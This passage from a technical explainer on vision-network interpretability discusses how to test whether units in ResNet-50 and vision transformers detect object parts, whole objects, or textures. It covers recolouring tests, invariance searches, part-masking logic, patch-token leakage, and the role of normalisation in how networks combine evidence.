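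A fuller test would record the unit's response while moving the whole picture, then the fox against a fixed background, and then the ears on a fixed fox. A unit that tolerates only movement of the whole picture may get all of its tolerance from the averaging. ViT-Base's final class token collects information from the patches through attention instead of a plain average, so any tolerance its numbers have to changes in position comes from training.

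### Recolouring an object

A colour test can take the same form:

1. Gather pictures of church tops without first checking whether the unit responds, and outline the church top in each.
2. Change the hue inside the outline but keep the lightness of every pixel, so that edges and texture survive. Use several colours, including some that churches never have.
3. Record the response to each version as a share of the original response.
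4. Recolour the background instead, to see what the editing does by itself.
5. Give other objects the usual colours of church tops and check that the unit stays low.

The last step guards against a unit that responds to the colour alone. Here are two imaginary units:

| Picture | Church-top unit | Grey-stone unit |
|---|---|---|
| Grey church top | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| The same church top in red | 3.8 | 0.9 |
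| The same church top in blue | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| Grey church top, background recoloured | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Car recoloured to the same grey | 0.3 | 2.9 |

A unit that detects church tops and a unit that detects grey stone will respond to nearly the same photographs if most church tops in the collection are grey. Recolouring distinguishes them, because the church-top unit keeps at least 90% of its response in every colour, while the grey-stone unit loses more than three quarters of its response.

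Unit 1878 responds to both foxes' ears and church tops, which usually have different colours, so it may tolerate some changes in colour. This is weak evidence, because the unit can have a different threshold for each class and may respond much more strongly to one than to the other.

Shape is harder to change by itself because altering an outline also stretches the texture inside it. For unit 1878, a researcher could widen a spire in small steps into a low roof, then do the same with a plain triangle of the same size and colour. If the unit's response fell at the same rate for both, "pointed triangle" would be a better name than "church top".

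### Searching for varied pictures

Editing an image tests only the changes a researcher thinks to make. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) instead used an algorithm to generate a set of images that all excite the same unit but differ from one another as much as possible.

The idea comes from two types of cell in the brain's primary visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain orientation and width, but only when the light and dark bands fall in the right places. A complex cell also responds to stripes of a certain orientation and width, but it does so wherever the bands fall, a property called phase invariance. Searching only for the single image that most excites each cell can produce the same patch of stripes for both, which hides this difference.

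Starting from random noise, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the pixels of all the pictures to increase this total:

total = Σ activation(i) + α Σ log P(i) + λ · D

The first sum adds up the unit's responses to the pictures. P(i) is the probability of picture i according to a separate model of natural images, and including this term discourages meaningless patterns. D is the distance between the two most similar pictures in the set, measured by the activations of the preceding layer. The constants α and λ set how much naturalness and variety count.

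Using the smallest distance instead of the average prevents the set from collapsing into near-duplicates. Suppose six striped pictures differ only in phase, which runs from 0 to 360 degrees. The average distance between pairs is 108 degrees whether three pictures are at 0 degrees and three at 180, or all six are evenly spaced. The smallest distance is 0 degrees in the clustered set and 60 in the even one. In a simulated complex cell, the search without the variety term produced the same picture four times out of six. With a suitable λ, the pictures were spread evenly over all phases.

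For each unit in a real network, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of its maximum. Because this is an average, a set of six pictures could in principle meet the threshold with five at maximum activation and one at only about 40%.

They first applied the method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In one layer with 256 units, the variety term increased the smallest distance at least twofold, and a hundredfold in some units, while reducing the activation by no more than 10%. Units in a copy of the network with random weights were much less invariant, so most of the invariance comes from training rather than the architecture.

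The tolerant units ranged between two types, *texture detectors* and *shape detectors*. One texture detector responds to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour. It tolerates changes in the position and orientation of the lines, but is sensitive to their spacing and colour. One shape detector responds to a circular pattern in the lower half of its field of view. It tolerates changes in the circle's size and colour, but is sensitive to its position.

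The shape detector result is close to a recolouring test of a single unit. No one set out to recolour the circle, but the algorithm's changes showed that the unit responds to it in different colour combinations. However, the algorithm changed size and colour together, so the effect of colour alone was not measured, and a circle is much simpler than a beak.

Two further measurements support the distinction. A texture detector should respond to any crop of a large picture filled with the texture it detects, and many units did. No such picture existed for shape detectors, which depend on a certain structure being in a certain place. In the second measurement, shape detectors still responded strongly when pairs of a unit's six pictures were blended, but blending destroyed the patterns that texture detectors depend on. Units that scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other.

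Unlike VGG-19, ResNet-50 had almost no phase-invariant units in its early layers, though those layers tolerated small local deformations. Both are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and they reach similar accuracy, so a unit's invariances can't be inferred from its network's type, training data or accuracy.

Pictures generated to visualise an averaged channel, such as unit 1890, can mislead. Maximising a channel over all positions at once produces a picture that excites it everywhere, so the picture looks shift-invariant whatever the channel detects. One VGG-19 unit preferred a circular pattern with rays pointing away from it, but when Cadena and colleagues generated a large picture to excite the unit at every position, the circle disappeared and the picture looked like a field of slanted edges.

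### Stretch and squeeze

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, extended the search to whole objects. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from a reference picture that strongly excites the target unit. It then looks for a new picture x that meets two goals:

- stretch: make the distance ‖h(x) − h(reference)‖ as large as possible
- squeeze: make the difference |a(x) − a(reference)| as small as possible

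Here a is the target unit's activation, and h is either the raw pixels or the activations of a chosen earlier layer. A picture can be far from the reference in a deep layer because the object has turned, whereas distance in pixels depends mostly on differences in brightness.

Both goals are necessary. When Tausani and colleagues used only the stretch, the pictures moved away from the reference but no longer excited the unit. When they used only the squeeze, the pictures excited the unit but ended up no farther from the reference than random starting pictures.

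A separate network generates each picture from a list of 4,096 numbers, and an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the lists, trying 50 pictures per round for up to 500 rounds. The algorithm favours pictures that are far from the reference and keep the unit's activation close to its original level. It ranks one picture above another if it does at least as well on both goals and better on one. Suppose picture A is at a distance of 200 from the reference and loses 10% of the activation, B is at 250 and loses 30%, and C is at 180 and loses 20%. A ranks above C because it is farther from the reference and loses less activation. B is farther away than A but loses more activation, so they share a rank. Within that rank, the algorithm gives priority to A because its activation is closer to the reference's. The algorithm needs only the unit's responses, not the network's weights, so neuroscientists could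 use it on living brains.

The researchers mainly tested 77 class scores in ResNet-50, such as the score for "cup". They used a standard version of the network and a "robust" version, which had also been trained to classify pictures containing small changes designed to fool it. In the robust network, stretching the pixels gave pictures at an average distance of 271 from the reference. Each picture has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so this distance is equivalent to changing every value by about 0.7. The score fell by 34% on average, so it was only approximately fixed. However, the reference pictures had been generated to make the score as high as possible, and most of the new pictures still produced scores in the top 0.1% of those for natural photographs.

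Rotating, shifting or resizing the reference changed the pixels less, but the most extreme of these edits reduced the score much more. A researcher who tried only these standard edits would have underestimated how much change the unit tolerates.

Reversing the two goals finds the smallest change that stops the unit responding. In the same network, a distance of 72, equivalent to changing each value by about 0.19, was enough to bring the score below zero. The unit kept responding after a very large change in one direction but stopped after a much smaller one in another, so a single number for its tolerance to change would be misleading.

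What changed in the pictures depended on where the stretching took place:

| Stretched layer | Main changes in the picture |
|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightness and contrast |
| Middle layer | Texture and colour |
| Deep layer | Viewpoint, or several objects instead of one |

Tausani and colleagues call these descriptions approximate. For example, stretching the pixels also changed the object's size. They trained a simple classifier to tell from a picture which layer they had stretched, and it was right almost always for the standard network and more than 80% of the time for the robust one. This confirms that the three sets of pictures differ, but not that "viewpoint" or "texture" accurately describes the difference.

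### When tolerance goes too far

A picture that keeps the cup score high but no longer looks like a cup is a false alarm. To check for false alarms, Tausani and colleagues showed each picture to 25 people for a twentieth of a second and asked them to choose one of 12 categories. For these tests, the search started from natural photographs.

People recognised the robust network's pictures much more often than the standard network's. The robust network's pictures were easiest to recognise after stretching the pixels and hardest after stretching the deep layer, while the standard network's deep-layer pictures were its easiest to recognise. The researchers saw similar trends when they repeated the search with ResNet-18 and VGG-16 and used other networks to classify the pictures.

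A deep-layer change that looks like a new viewpoint to the researchers may have removed some of what people use to recognise the object. People identified the pictures that most excited the robust network's units about as accurately as real photographs, so those pictures did not reveal this problem. It appeared only in pictures far from the reference.

In a vision transformer, stretching the middle layers produced pictures very similar to those made by stretching the deep layers, and other networks recognised both kinds more easily than pictures made by stretching the pixels. This similarity fits the view that transformers build up their features in less distinct stages than convolutional networks do.

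A cup score can stay high when the viewpoint changes even if no single hidden unit keeps responding, because class scores combine evidence from many units and different units might support the score from different angles. Tausani and colleagues also targeted hidden units, which are closer to part detectors, testing 50 in each of two ResNet-50 layers, but for these they stretched only the pixels. The resulting pictures often made it easier to identify the region each unit depended on, because that region kept its main features while its surroundings varied.

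A search of this kind shows that a unit still responds after at least one large change, but not that it responds after every change of the same sort. A beak unit might respond to one unusual angle that the algorithm happened to find, but not to most others. The search is also limited to pictures the generator can produce. A researcher could use it to find which properties seem to vary freely, then edit real photographs to vary each property and count how often the unit still responds.

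## Telling part detectors from whole-object detectors

A part detector responds to one part of an object, such as a squirrel's tail, even when the rest of the object is hidden. A whole-object detector responds to the squirrel as a whole, and no single part accounts for its response. The two are easy to confuse because most pictures of squirrels show a tail.

In the March 2025 version of VisionLogic, Geng and colleagues describe units that seem to detect whole objects. The highest-ranked units for churches and squirrels stayed active whichever single part of the object the researchers masked, and switched off when they masked the whole object. This happened in both ResNet and a vision transformer, and they concluded that top-ranked units typically encode an object's overall structure. Fewer classes shared these units than shared part detectors. That makes sense if the units do track whole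 objects, because an object's overall shape helps to identify fewer classes than a part such as a beak, which many bird species have.

The evidence covers only two classes, and the later version leaves it out of the main text. A more basic problem is that a unit can pass the test without representing the whole object.

### A unit that only adds up parts

A hypothetical unit adds 0.5 for a squirrel's head, 0.4 for its body and 0.3 for its tail, and counts as active at 0.6 or above. When the whole squirrel is visible, the unit's value is 1.2. Masking only the head lowers the value to 0.7, only the body to 0.8 and only the tail to 0.9, so the unit stays active each time. Masking all three lowers it to 0, and the unit becomes inactive.

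The church and squirrel units showed the same pattern. But the imaginary unit would respond just as strongly to a head, a body and a tail in three separate corners of the picture, because it adds up the parts regardless of how they fit together.

Changing the threshold makes the same unit look like a different kind of detector:

| Threshold | Head masked (0.7) | Body masked (0.8) | Tail masked (0.9) | What the unit appears to detect |
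|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | On | On | On | The whole squirrel |
| 0.75 | Off | On | On | The head |
| 0.85 | Off | Off | On | The head and body together |
| 1.0 | Off | Off | Off | All three parts together |

VisionLogic sets a unit's threshold separately for each class, so the same unit could look like a head detector in one class and a whole-object detector in another. Top-ranked units may be especially likely to look like whole-object detectors, because they respond strongly and their activations are probably well above the threshold.

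The sizes of the drops don't depend on the threshold. Adding up the drops from masking each part separately and dividing by the full response gives a ratio. For the adding unit, the drops of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 sum to the full response of 1.2, so the ratio is 1. If any one part is enough for a full response, masking a single part changes nothing and the ratio is 0. If the unit responds only when all three parts are visible, masking any one of them removes the full response and the ratio is 3. A pure head detector also has a ratio of 1, but its entire drop comes from masking the head.

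### Four kinds of unit and four tests

The table below compares four imaginary units. The adding unit has a threshold of 0.6, and the arrangement unit is active when it detects at least two parts in the right relative positions.

| What the unit responds to | Mask one part | Mask all parts | Show one part alone | Scramble the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One part (the head) | Off for the head, on for the others | Off | On for the head only | On |
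| Any part | On | Off | On for every part | On |
| Sum of parts | On | Off | Off | On |
| Parts in the right arrangement | On | Off | Off | Off |

Masking one part at a time identifies the head detector, provided the researcher tries every part. Masking all the parts confirms that the four units respond to the squirrel and not to the background, but it doesn't distinguish the units from each other. Showing each part alone identifies the unit that responds to any part. Scrambling the parts distinguishes the unit that adds them up from the unit that depends on their arrangement.

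Geng and colleagues' evidence for whole-object units comes from masking one part and masking everything. This evidence rules out a detector of a single part but fits the other three rows equally well. Applying the March 2025 version's sufficiency check to each part in turn would also rule out a unit that responds to any part, but not the adding unit.

Scrambling is the hardest of these tests to do well. Cutting up a picture of a squirrel adds new edges and breaks the animal's outline, so even a unit that ignores arrangement might respond less. One control is to cut along the same lines and put the pieces back in their original order with small gaps between them. Another solution is to generate pictures that look intact in both arrangements. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) does this with sets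 of 16 patches that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

### Searching for sets of patches that are enough

These tests assume that the researcher knows which regions count as parts. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) instead divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that kept a whole classifier's confidence at 90% or more of its level for the full picture when all other patches were blurred. They then deleted patches from each set one at a time and counted how many of the reduced sets kept at least half of the original confidence.

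If a classifier depends on every patch in a set, deleting one makes its confidence collapse, so few reduced sets keep confidence high enough to pass. If it adds up evidence across patches, its confidence declines gradually and many reduced sets pass. When one picture has many different sufficient sets, the classifier is closer to a logical "or", because any one of them is enough.

Jiang and colleagues ran the search on 5,000 ImageNet pictures with 13 models, including these five:

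| Model | Sufficient sets per picture | Patches per set | Reduced sets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

Two transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-S, and one convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, all appear to add up evidence far more than ResNet-50 does. The distilled DeiT-S, which learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, is much closer to ResNet-50. In further experiments, most of the difference came from normalization, the step that rescales activations inside a network, rather than from the choice between convolution and attention.

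The averages in the last column may depend heavily on a few pictures, because each extra patch in a set doubles the number of possible subsets. The results are also for class scores, which combine many units. A final layer that adds up the outputs of separate head, body and tail detectors would produce gradual declines even if every unit detected only one part. Running the same search on a single unit's value would show whether that unit adds up parts itself.

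### When averaging makes a local detector look global

In ResNet-50, averaging over positions can turn a local detector into an adding unit. Suppose a channel gives 4.9 wherever it finds reddish fur and 0 elsewhere. A squirrel's head covers 5 of the 49 positions, its body 4 and its tail 3. The head then contributes 5 × 4.9 / 49 = 0.5 to the average, the body 0.4 and the tail 0.3, for a total of 1.2. These values match those of the imaginary unit above, but this channel detects only fur, so a reddish fur hat covering 12 positions would also give 1.2.

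The feature map before averaging can help show whether a channel detects fur or the whole squirrel. A researcher could mask the squirrel's head and read the channel's value over the tail. A fur detector would still give 4.9 there. The value from a whole-squirrel detector should fall, because each position in the last layer draws on a wide area of the picture and the missing head could affect it. No change would suggest that the channel only appears to detect the whole squirrel because its values are averaged.

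### How often single filters match named parts

Early studies of convolutional networks suggested that filters commonly detect parts, but the evidence was mostly a few striking pictures. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) checked this in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, using 105 labelled parts from 16 kinds of object. Their main network was a version of AlexNet further trained to locate objects.

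They treated each peak in a filter's feature map as a detection of a part. The image area that influences a peak is usually much larger than the part, so for each filter-part pair they trained a correction that moved and resized the detection's box. They counted a detection as correct if its box overlapped a labelled part with an IoU of at least 0.4. They scored each filter by average precision, which penalises both missed parts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100.

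In the last convolutional layer, the best single filter for each part scored 19.0 on average, or 6.1 without the box correction. Choosing a combination of filters for each part, about 19 on average, gave an average score of 24.2.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as having emerged in the network if its best combination scored above 30, and 34 of the 105 parts met this threshold. When they ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances, the number rose to 71. Many combinations that found most instances of a part therefore also responded often to other things.

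The results varied widely between parts:

| Part | Best single filter | Best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Horse's torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 |
| Horse's ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Larger parts generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and score. The improvement for cows' heads required 34 filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues infer that different filters learn different appearances of the same part. InceptionV1 similarly has separate units for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads.

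These scores were modest even though the test favoured the network. The test used pictures from the network's training set and cropped them around the object, so false alarms elsewhere in a scene did not count.

In a second experiment, people looked at the ten pictures of each kind of object to which a filter responded most strongly, and judged whether the filter highlighted the same thing in at least seven of them. For a given kind of object, only 7% of the 256 filters matched a named part on average. Another 10% matched something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or an assembly of several parts. People saw no common theme for 78% of the filters.

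Setting filters to zero one at a time showed that an average of only nine per class had a marked effect on that class's score. Of these, 40% matched a named part and another 30% matched something else, mostly pieces of parts or groups of parts. One filter that affected the bird score responded to the wing and tail together, so it detected more than a single part but not clearly the whole bird.

This probably affects the examples in VisionLogic too. Geng and colleagues look at the units that contribute most to each decision. Recognisable parts are likely to be much more common among these units than in the layer as a whole, so the birds' heads and foxes' ears in the paper are a poor guide to what a typical unit detects.

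The name people give a filter can also depend on which objects they look at. One AlexNet filter responded to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Someone who saw only cars would have called it a wheel detector. The filter might respond to whatever holds an object up, or it might be polysemantic.

Whether classes share a unit is an equally uncertain guide to whether it detects a part or a whole object. Geng and colleagues' later version reports one ConvNeXt unit that helped explain at least 1% of the training pictures in each of 534 classes. That unit almost certainly doesn't detect one kind of whole object, but it could detect a common part, a general texture or several unrelated things. A unit used by only one class might still detect a part that only that class has, such as an elephant's trunk.

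### Finding the source of a class-token unit's response

A unit in a vision transformer's final class token has no feature map, so one can't compare its value over a squirrel's head with its value over the tail. To choose where to blur, Geng and colleagues compute a heatmap from the patch tokens entering the last layer. By then, eleven layers of attention have mixed information between patches, so a bright spot over the head could come from information that started at the tail. Blurring the head and rerunning the network still tests whether the unit depends on the head, because blurring changes the input pixels.

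Researchers also often use the class token's attention weights as a map, assuming that the class token is mainly a weighted average of patch information. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested this assumption in four sizes of DINOv2 with register tokens, which are extra tokens that correspond to no patch and can store information about the whole picture. In the last layer, they let the class token attend only to patches or only to registers, and compared each output with the normal one.

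Attending only to patches gave almost the same representation as usual in the two smaller models, but not in the two larger ones. For one picture in the largest model, the patch-only output had a cosine similarity of −0.009 to the normal output, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The attention map for that picture looked clean, but it was almost no help in working out where the class token's content came from.

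Lappe and Giese found a similar problem in large models without registers. It arises because the class token carries forward information from earlier layers, which a map of the last layer's attention leaves out. The maps seem more reliable for models the size of ViT-Base, although these experiments covered only DINOv2.

### Patch tokens that carry the rest of the object

A patch token has a definite place in the picture, but a token over a bird's head may also contain information about the bird's wings. This complicates using that token to search for a head detector. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) call this intra-object leakage in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*. They measure it with photographs of birds and faces whose labels describe parts, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a nose.

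They divided each object into parts and trained a simple linear classifier on the features from each part. If the head's features describe only the head, they should predict a bird's beak colour much better than the wing's features do. The *part specificity* score measures this difference:

PS = (accuracy using features from the correct part) − (accuracy using features from the other parts)

Accuracy here is mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1. If features from the head predict head attributes with a score of 0.50 and features from other parts predict them with a score of 0.48, the specificity for heads is 0.02. The final score is the average specificity over all the labelled parts.

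A low score might reflect correlations between the parts of real birds rather than leakage, since a bird with a black head often has black wings. Aniraj and colleagues therefore computed the score in two ways. With *late masking*, the transformer processes the whole picture, and they then average the patch tokens that lie on one part. With *early masking*, they block attention between parts in every layer, so the head's features never receive information from the wings. Any correlation that remains under early masking comes from the birds themselves.

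| Model | Birds, late masking | Birds, early masking | Faces, late masking | Faces, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Across the seven models that Aniraj and colleagues tested both ways, early masking multiplied the score for faces by about 4 to 15. For birds, it multiplied the score by 1.2 to 3.7, with hardly any difference for MAE, a model that learns by reconstructing hidden patches. The researchers suggest that the effect is smaller for birds because the colours of a bird's parts are more closely related than, say, wearing a hat and smiling.

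Leakage in faces looks substantial, but part of the gap between late and early masking could come from another difference between them. Late masking uses an average of patch tokens, while early masking uses a separate class token for each part.

Like the part-matching tests, the study measures whole feature vectors rather than individual units, so a head-detecting unit could be unaffected by wings even where the classifiers predicted wing colour from the head. All the models were vision transformers, and none was trained only to classify labelled pictures, as the ViT-Base in VisionLogic was. Late positions in a convolutional network also draw on much of the picture, so the same test might find leakage there too.

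Patch tokens also carry information about which object they belong to. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to decide from two patch tokens whether the patches lay on the same object. The classifier was right 90.2% of the time with DINOv2-Large, 84.2% with a transformer trained on labelled images and 76.3% with MAE, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different".

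The probe did less well when it could only compare each number in one token with the same number in the other, which suggests that the information is spread over many directions. A transformer might therefore represent a squirrel through relations between its patch tokens, without any single unit for the animal as a whole. Searching units one at a time would miss this.

*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that the link between patches of the same object weakens with distance. In large objects, a similar classifier put the average probability that two such patches belonged together at 0.74 when they were at most three patches apart, but at only about 0.5 when they were more than 15 apart. These results came from an early layer of DINOv3, and information may travel further in later layers. The classifier also linked a part to the rest of its object as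 readily as it linked two patches within the whole, so the tokens did not keep a mug's handle separate from the mug.

### Keeping the parts separate

Aniraj and colleagues propose a model that prevents leakage by design. Its first stage learns to divide an object into parts, and its second stage processes each part separately, with no attention between them. The best version had higher part specificity than a single-stage model, at 0.056 versus 0.035 for birds and 0.167 versus 0.017 for faces.

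They also tested whether the model bases its predictions on the right place in chest X-rays, by checking whether the part that most strongly predicted each sign of disease overlapped the area radiologists had marked. The share of cases with an overlap rose from 58% to 76%. But a single shared pixel counted as an overlap, and this version of the model tends to produce larger parts, which are more likely to touch the marked area by chance. Another version separated the parts just as strictly but had an overlap in only 56% of cases, so separating the parts doesn't explain the improvement alone.

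Separating the parts reduced the speed from 310 to 143 pictures per second. Using only the isolated parts lowered the average precision for face attributes from 72.0 to 63.5, but barely changed it for birds. Adding the first stage's predictions to the second's raised the precision for faces to 73.9. However, the first stage can use leaked information, so the combined prediction no longer depends only on the correct part.

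This remedy requires training a new model, so it can't show what the units of an existing one detect. Early masking can help because it works without changing a transformer's weights. To test a unit thought to detect beaks, a researcher could block attention between the beak's patches and all the others, then measure how much of the unit's response remains. This isolates one part without blur or noise. However, the network has never processed pictures this way, so the researcher should also isolate other regions of the same size and check that the unit's response to them stays low.

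## Comparing convolutional networks with transformers

Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, the March 2025 version of VisionLogic, that convolutional networks and transformers learn similar concepts. They also report that a transformer has more predicates that encode or react to a given concept, while a convolutional network encodes each concept more distinctly. If this is right, a search for beak detectors should find many units in ViT-Base that each respond partly to beaks, but only a few in ResNet-50, which respond to little besides beaks.

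Evidence for the first claim includes photographs in which a ResNet-50 unit and a ViT-Base unit depend on the same part of the same animal. The networks therefore share at least some concepts, but a few chosen pictures can't show how many they share. The main numerical evidence for the second claim is a count of the predicates active in each picture.

### Counting predicates

The counts cover four networks, including Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the picture.

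| Network | Main operation | Active per picture, March 2025 (mean) | Active per picture, later version (median) | Selected per picture, later version (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 9.49 | 2 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Convolution | 33.75 | 9 | 4 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention | 42.63 | 7 | 3 |
| Swin-T | Attention | 53.58 | 15 | 7 |

The March version uses one threshold per predicate for all classes, and a picture can activate any predicate in the network. The later version uses a separate threshold for each class and counts only the predicates of the class that the network chose, which is one reason its numbers are lower.

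ConvNeXt, which has no attention, does not fit the claim. Its mean count is 3.6 times ResNet-50's, and in the later version it has more active predicates than ViT-Base. Counts for whole classes show the same pattern. A typical class has 7 predicates in ResNet-50, 81 in ConvNeXt, 95 in ViT-Base and 133 in Swin-T. On these counts, ResNet-50 differs from three newer designs, one of which is convolutional.

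They also don't measure how widely a network spreads each concept. A picture with eight active predicates might contain four concepts with two predicates each, or eight concepts with one each. Geng and colleagues describe seeing more of this spreading in transformers but give no figures. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher could mask a bird's beak and count how many predicates switch off. That count would still mix units that detect beaks with units that merely react to them, especially in a transformer, where the tokens for one part of an object also carry information about other parts.

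The March thresholds may also have inflated the counts for some networks. For positive values, a unit's threshold was its lowest value among the pictures in which it contributed more than any other unit. Suppose the top three contributions to a score are typically 5, 1 and 1 in one network, and 2.4, 2.3 and 2.3 in another. A unit in the second network can be the top contributor with a much smaller value, so its threshold will be lower and more pictures will pass it. A high count may therefore mean only that contributions are spread evenly across units, regardless of what those units detect.

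### What differs besides attention

Geng and colleagues suggest three causes for the difference but do not test them. Convolutional networks may have more predicates in total, ReLU may encourage sparse activity, and attention may favour different representations from convolution. Comparing the four networks can't separate these causes, because the networks differ in several ways at once.

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Base | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
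|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers entering the final layer | 2,048 | 1,024 | 768 | 768 |
| Possible signs | Zero or positive | Both | Both | Both |
| Summary of the picture | Average over positions | Average over positions | Class token | Average over positions |
| Normalisation | Batch | Layer | Layer | Layer |

The total number of predicates poorly explains how many are active per picture. In March, ResNet-50 had 1,944 usable predicates, ViT-Base had 1,465, and Swin-T had 1,460. ConvNeXt had the fewest, 1,303, but had far more active per picture than ResNet-50.

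The width of the final layer fits the March data better, since the mean count rises as that layer narrows from 2,048 numbers to 1,024 to 768. A network with fewer numbers may need to combine more of them to distinguish 1,000 classes. The later medians weaken this explanation, because ViT-Base is narrower than ConvNeXt but has fewer active predicates.

The sign of a unit's value matters because a negative value can support a class through a negative weight. If the weight for "jay" is −0.3, a value of −2 adds 0.6 to the jay score. A ResNet-50 unit with that weight can never support "jay", because its value can't fall below zero. VisionLogic's separate predicates for positive and negative values let one unit stand for two unrelated things. They don't double the count for a single picture, because a value can't be both positive and negative. A fair comparison would treat the two signs as separate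 units in every network and report how often each is used.

The class token can't account for the high counts, because Swin-T has the highest and, like ResNet-50, averages over positions instead of using a class token. Accuracy doesn't explain them either, since ResNet-50 classified 80.9% of the validation pictures correctly, ViT-Base 81.1% and Swin-T 81.5%. But networks with similar accuracy can have been trained very differently, and the training recipe matters in several of the studies below.

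That leaves normalisation. ResNet-50 is the only one of the four that uses the batch version.

### Changing the normalisation

Jiang and colleagues tested normalisation directly while searching for small sets of patches that keep a classifier confident. They call networks that add up evidence from many patches, such as ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T, *compositional*. More *disjunctive* networks, such as ResNet-50, lose confidence quickly when a patch is missing, but other sets of patches can also keep them confident.

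To find the cause, they altered ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T step by step and retrained them. They first reduced the area each layer draws on, using 3 by 3 filters in ConvNeXt and 4 by 4 attention windows in Swin's first two stages. They then replaced layer normalisation with batch or group normalisation. None of these changes reduced accuracy on ImageNet. The table shows how many reduced sets kept at least half of the original confidence, which they used to measure compositional behaviour.

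| Version | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|
| Original, layer normalisation | 5,360 | 7,268 |
| Smaller area, layer normalisation | 3,090 | 4,276 |
| Smaller area, group normalisation | 7,477 | 7,039 |
| Smaller area, batch normalisation | 673 | 943 |

Reducing the area cut the counts by about 40%. Switching from layer to batch normalisation cut them by a further 78% in both networks. The altered Swin-T still uses attention, but its count is much closer to ResNet-50's 297 than to its original count.

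Larger sets have more subsets, so set size can distort these counts. It does not explain the drop with batch normalisation, where the average set shrank only from 6.56 to 6.50 patches in ConvNeXt and from 7.46 to 7.18 in Swin. The sets grew with group normalisation, so their size may account for part of that rise in the counts.

An example shows how normalisation could have this effect. Suppose five channels have the values 8, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Layer normalisation subtracts their mean, 2.4, and divides by their standard deviation, 2.8, giving 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first channel rises to 80, the result is the same, because the channels share one scale. Batch normalisation uses a separate mean and standard deviation for each channel, which are fixed after training. If every mean and standard deviation is 1, the first channel goes from 7 to 79 while the others stay at 0. With hundreds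 of channels, a layer-normalised value can exceed 2, but it still has a maximum, whereas batch normalisation sets none.

Jiang and colleagues propose that a few large activations dominate the decision in networks with batch normalisation. Their plot of the last block of ConvNeXt supports this, since the strongest channels stood out much more with batch normalisation than with the other two kinds of normalisation.

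The same effect could explain why one unit is enough to determine the class of a typical picture in ResNet-50, while the other three networks need three to seven. This is a guess, because Geng and colleagues did not count predicates in the altered networks. Counting them would be an easy test. If normalisation is the cause, Swin-T with batch normalisation should have a count near ResNet-50's.

The distilled DeiT-S is also much less compositional than the ordinary one, so training can have a similar effect to normalisation.

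In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested whether the networks rely on the same image regions. They identified the regions that mattered most to one network, showed only those to another, and measured the second network's confidence. Regions from older convolutional networks produced high confidence in every type of network, but regions from ConvNeXt produced much lower confidence in the older networks. The older networks seem to use a smaller range of features, most of which the newer ones also use.

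Convolutional networks, ConvNeXts and transformers formed separate groups on a map of these similarities. The versions with batch normalisation stayed in their original groups, so normalisation changed how the networks combined evidence more than which regions they used. Even if both families learn similar concepts, they may not rely on them equally. Averaging the predictions of ConvNeXt-T, Swin-T and a ResNet-50 gave 82.9% accuracy, against 82.1% for the best of the three alone, as expected if their mistakes partly differ.

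### Sensitivity to arrangement in 86 models

A model can combine many patches without registering how they fit together. *When Models See Wholes*, a conference abstract by Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026), reports how sensitive 86 models are to this arrangement. Transformers trained without labels or with captions were highly sensitive to it. Convolutional networks and transformers trained on labelled pictures "fail", even when their accuracy is the same.

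The full paper, by Doshi and colleagues, reports models' scores on the visual anagrams described earlier. A model scores a point only if it picks the right category, out of nine, for both pictures in a pair, so guessing would succeed about 1.2% of the time.

| Model | Training | Both pictures recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 23.61% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Pictures alone | 61.11% |
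| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Pictures and text | 77.78% |

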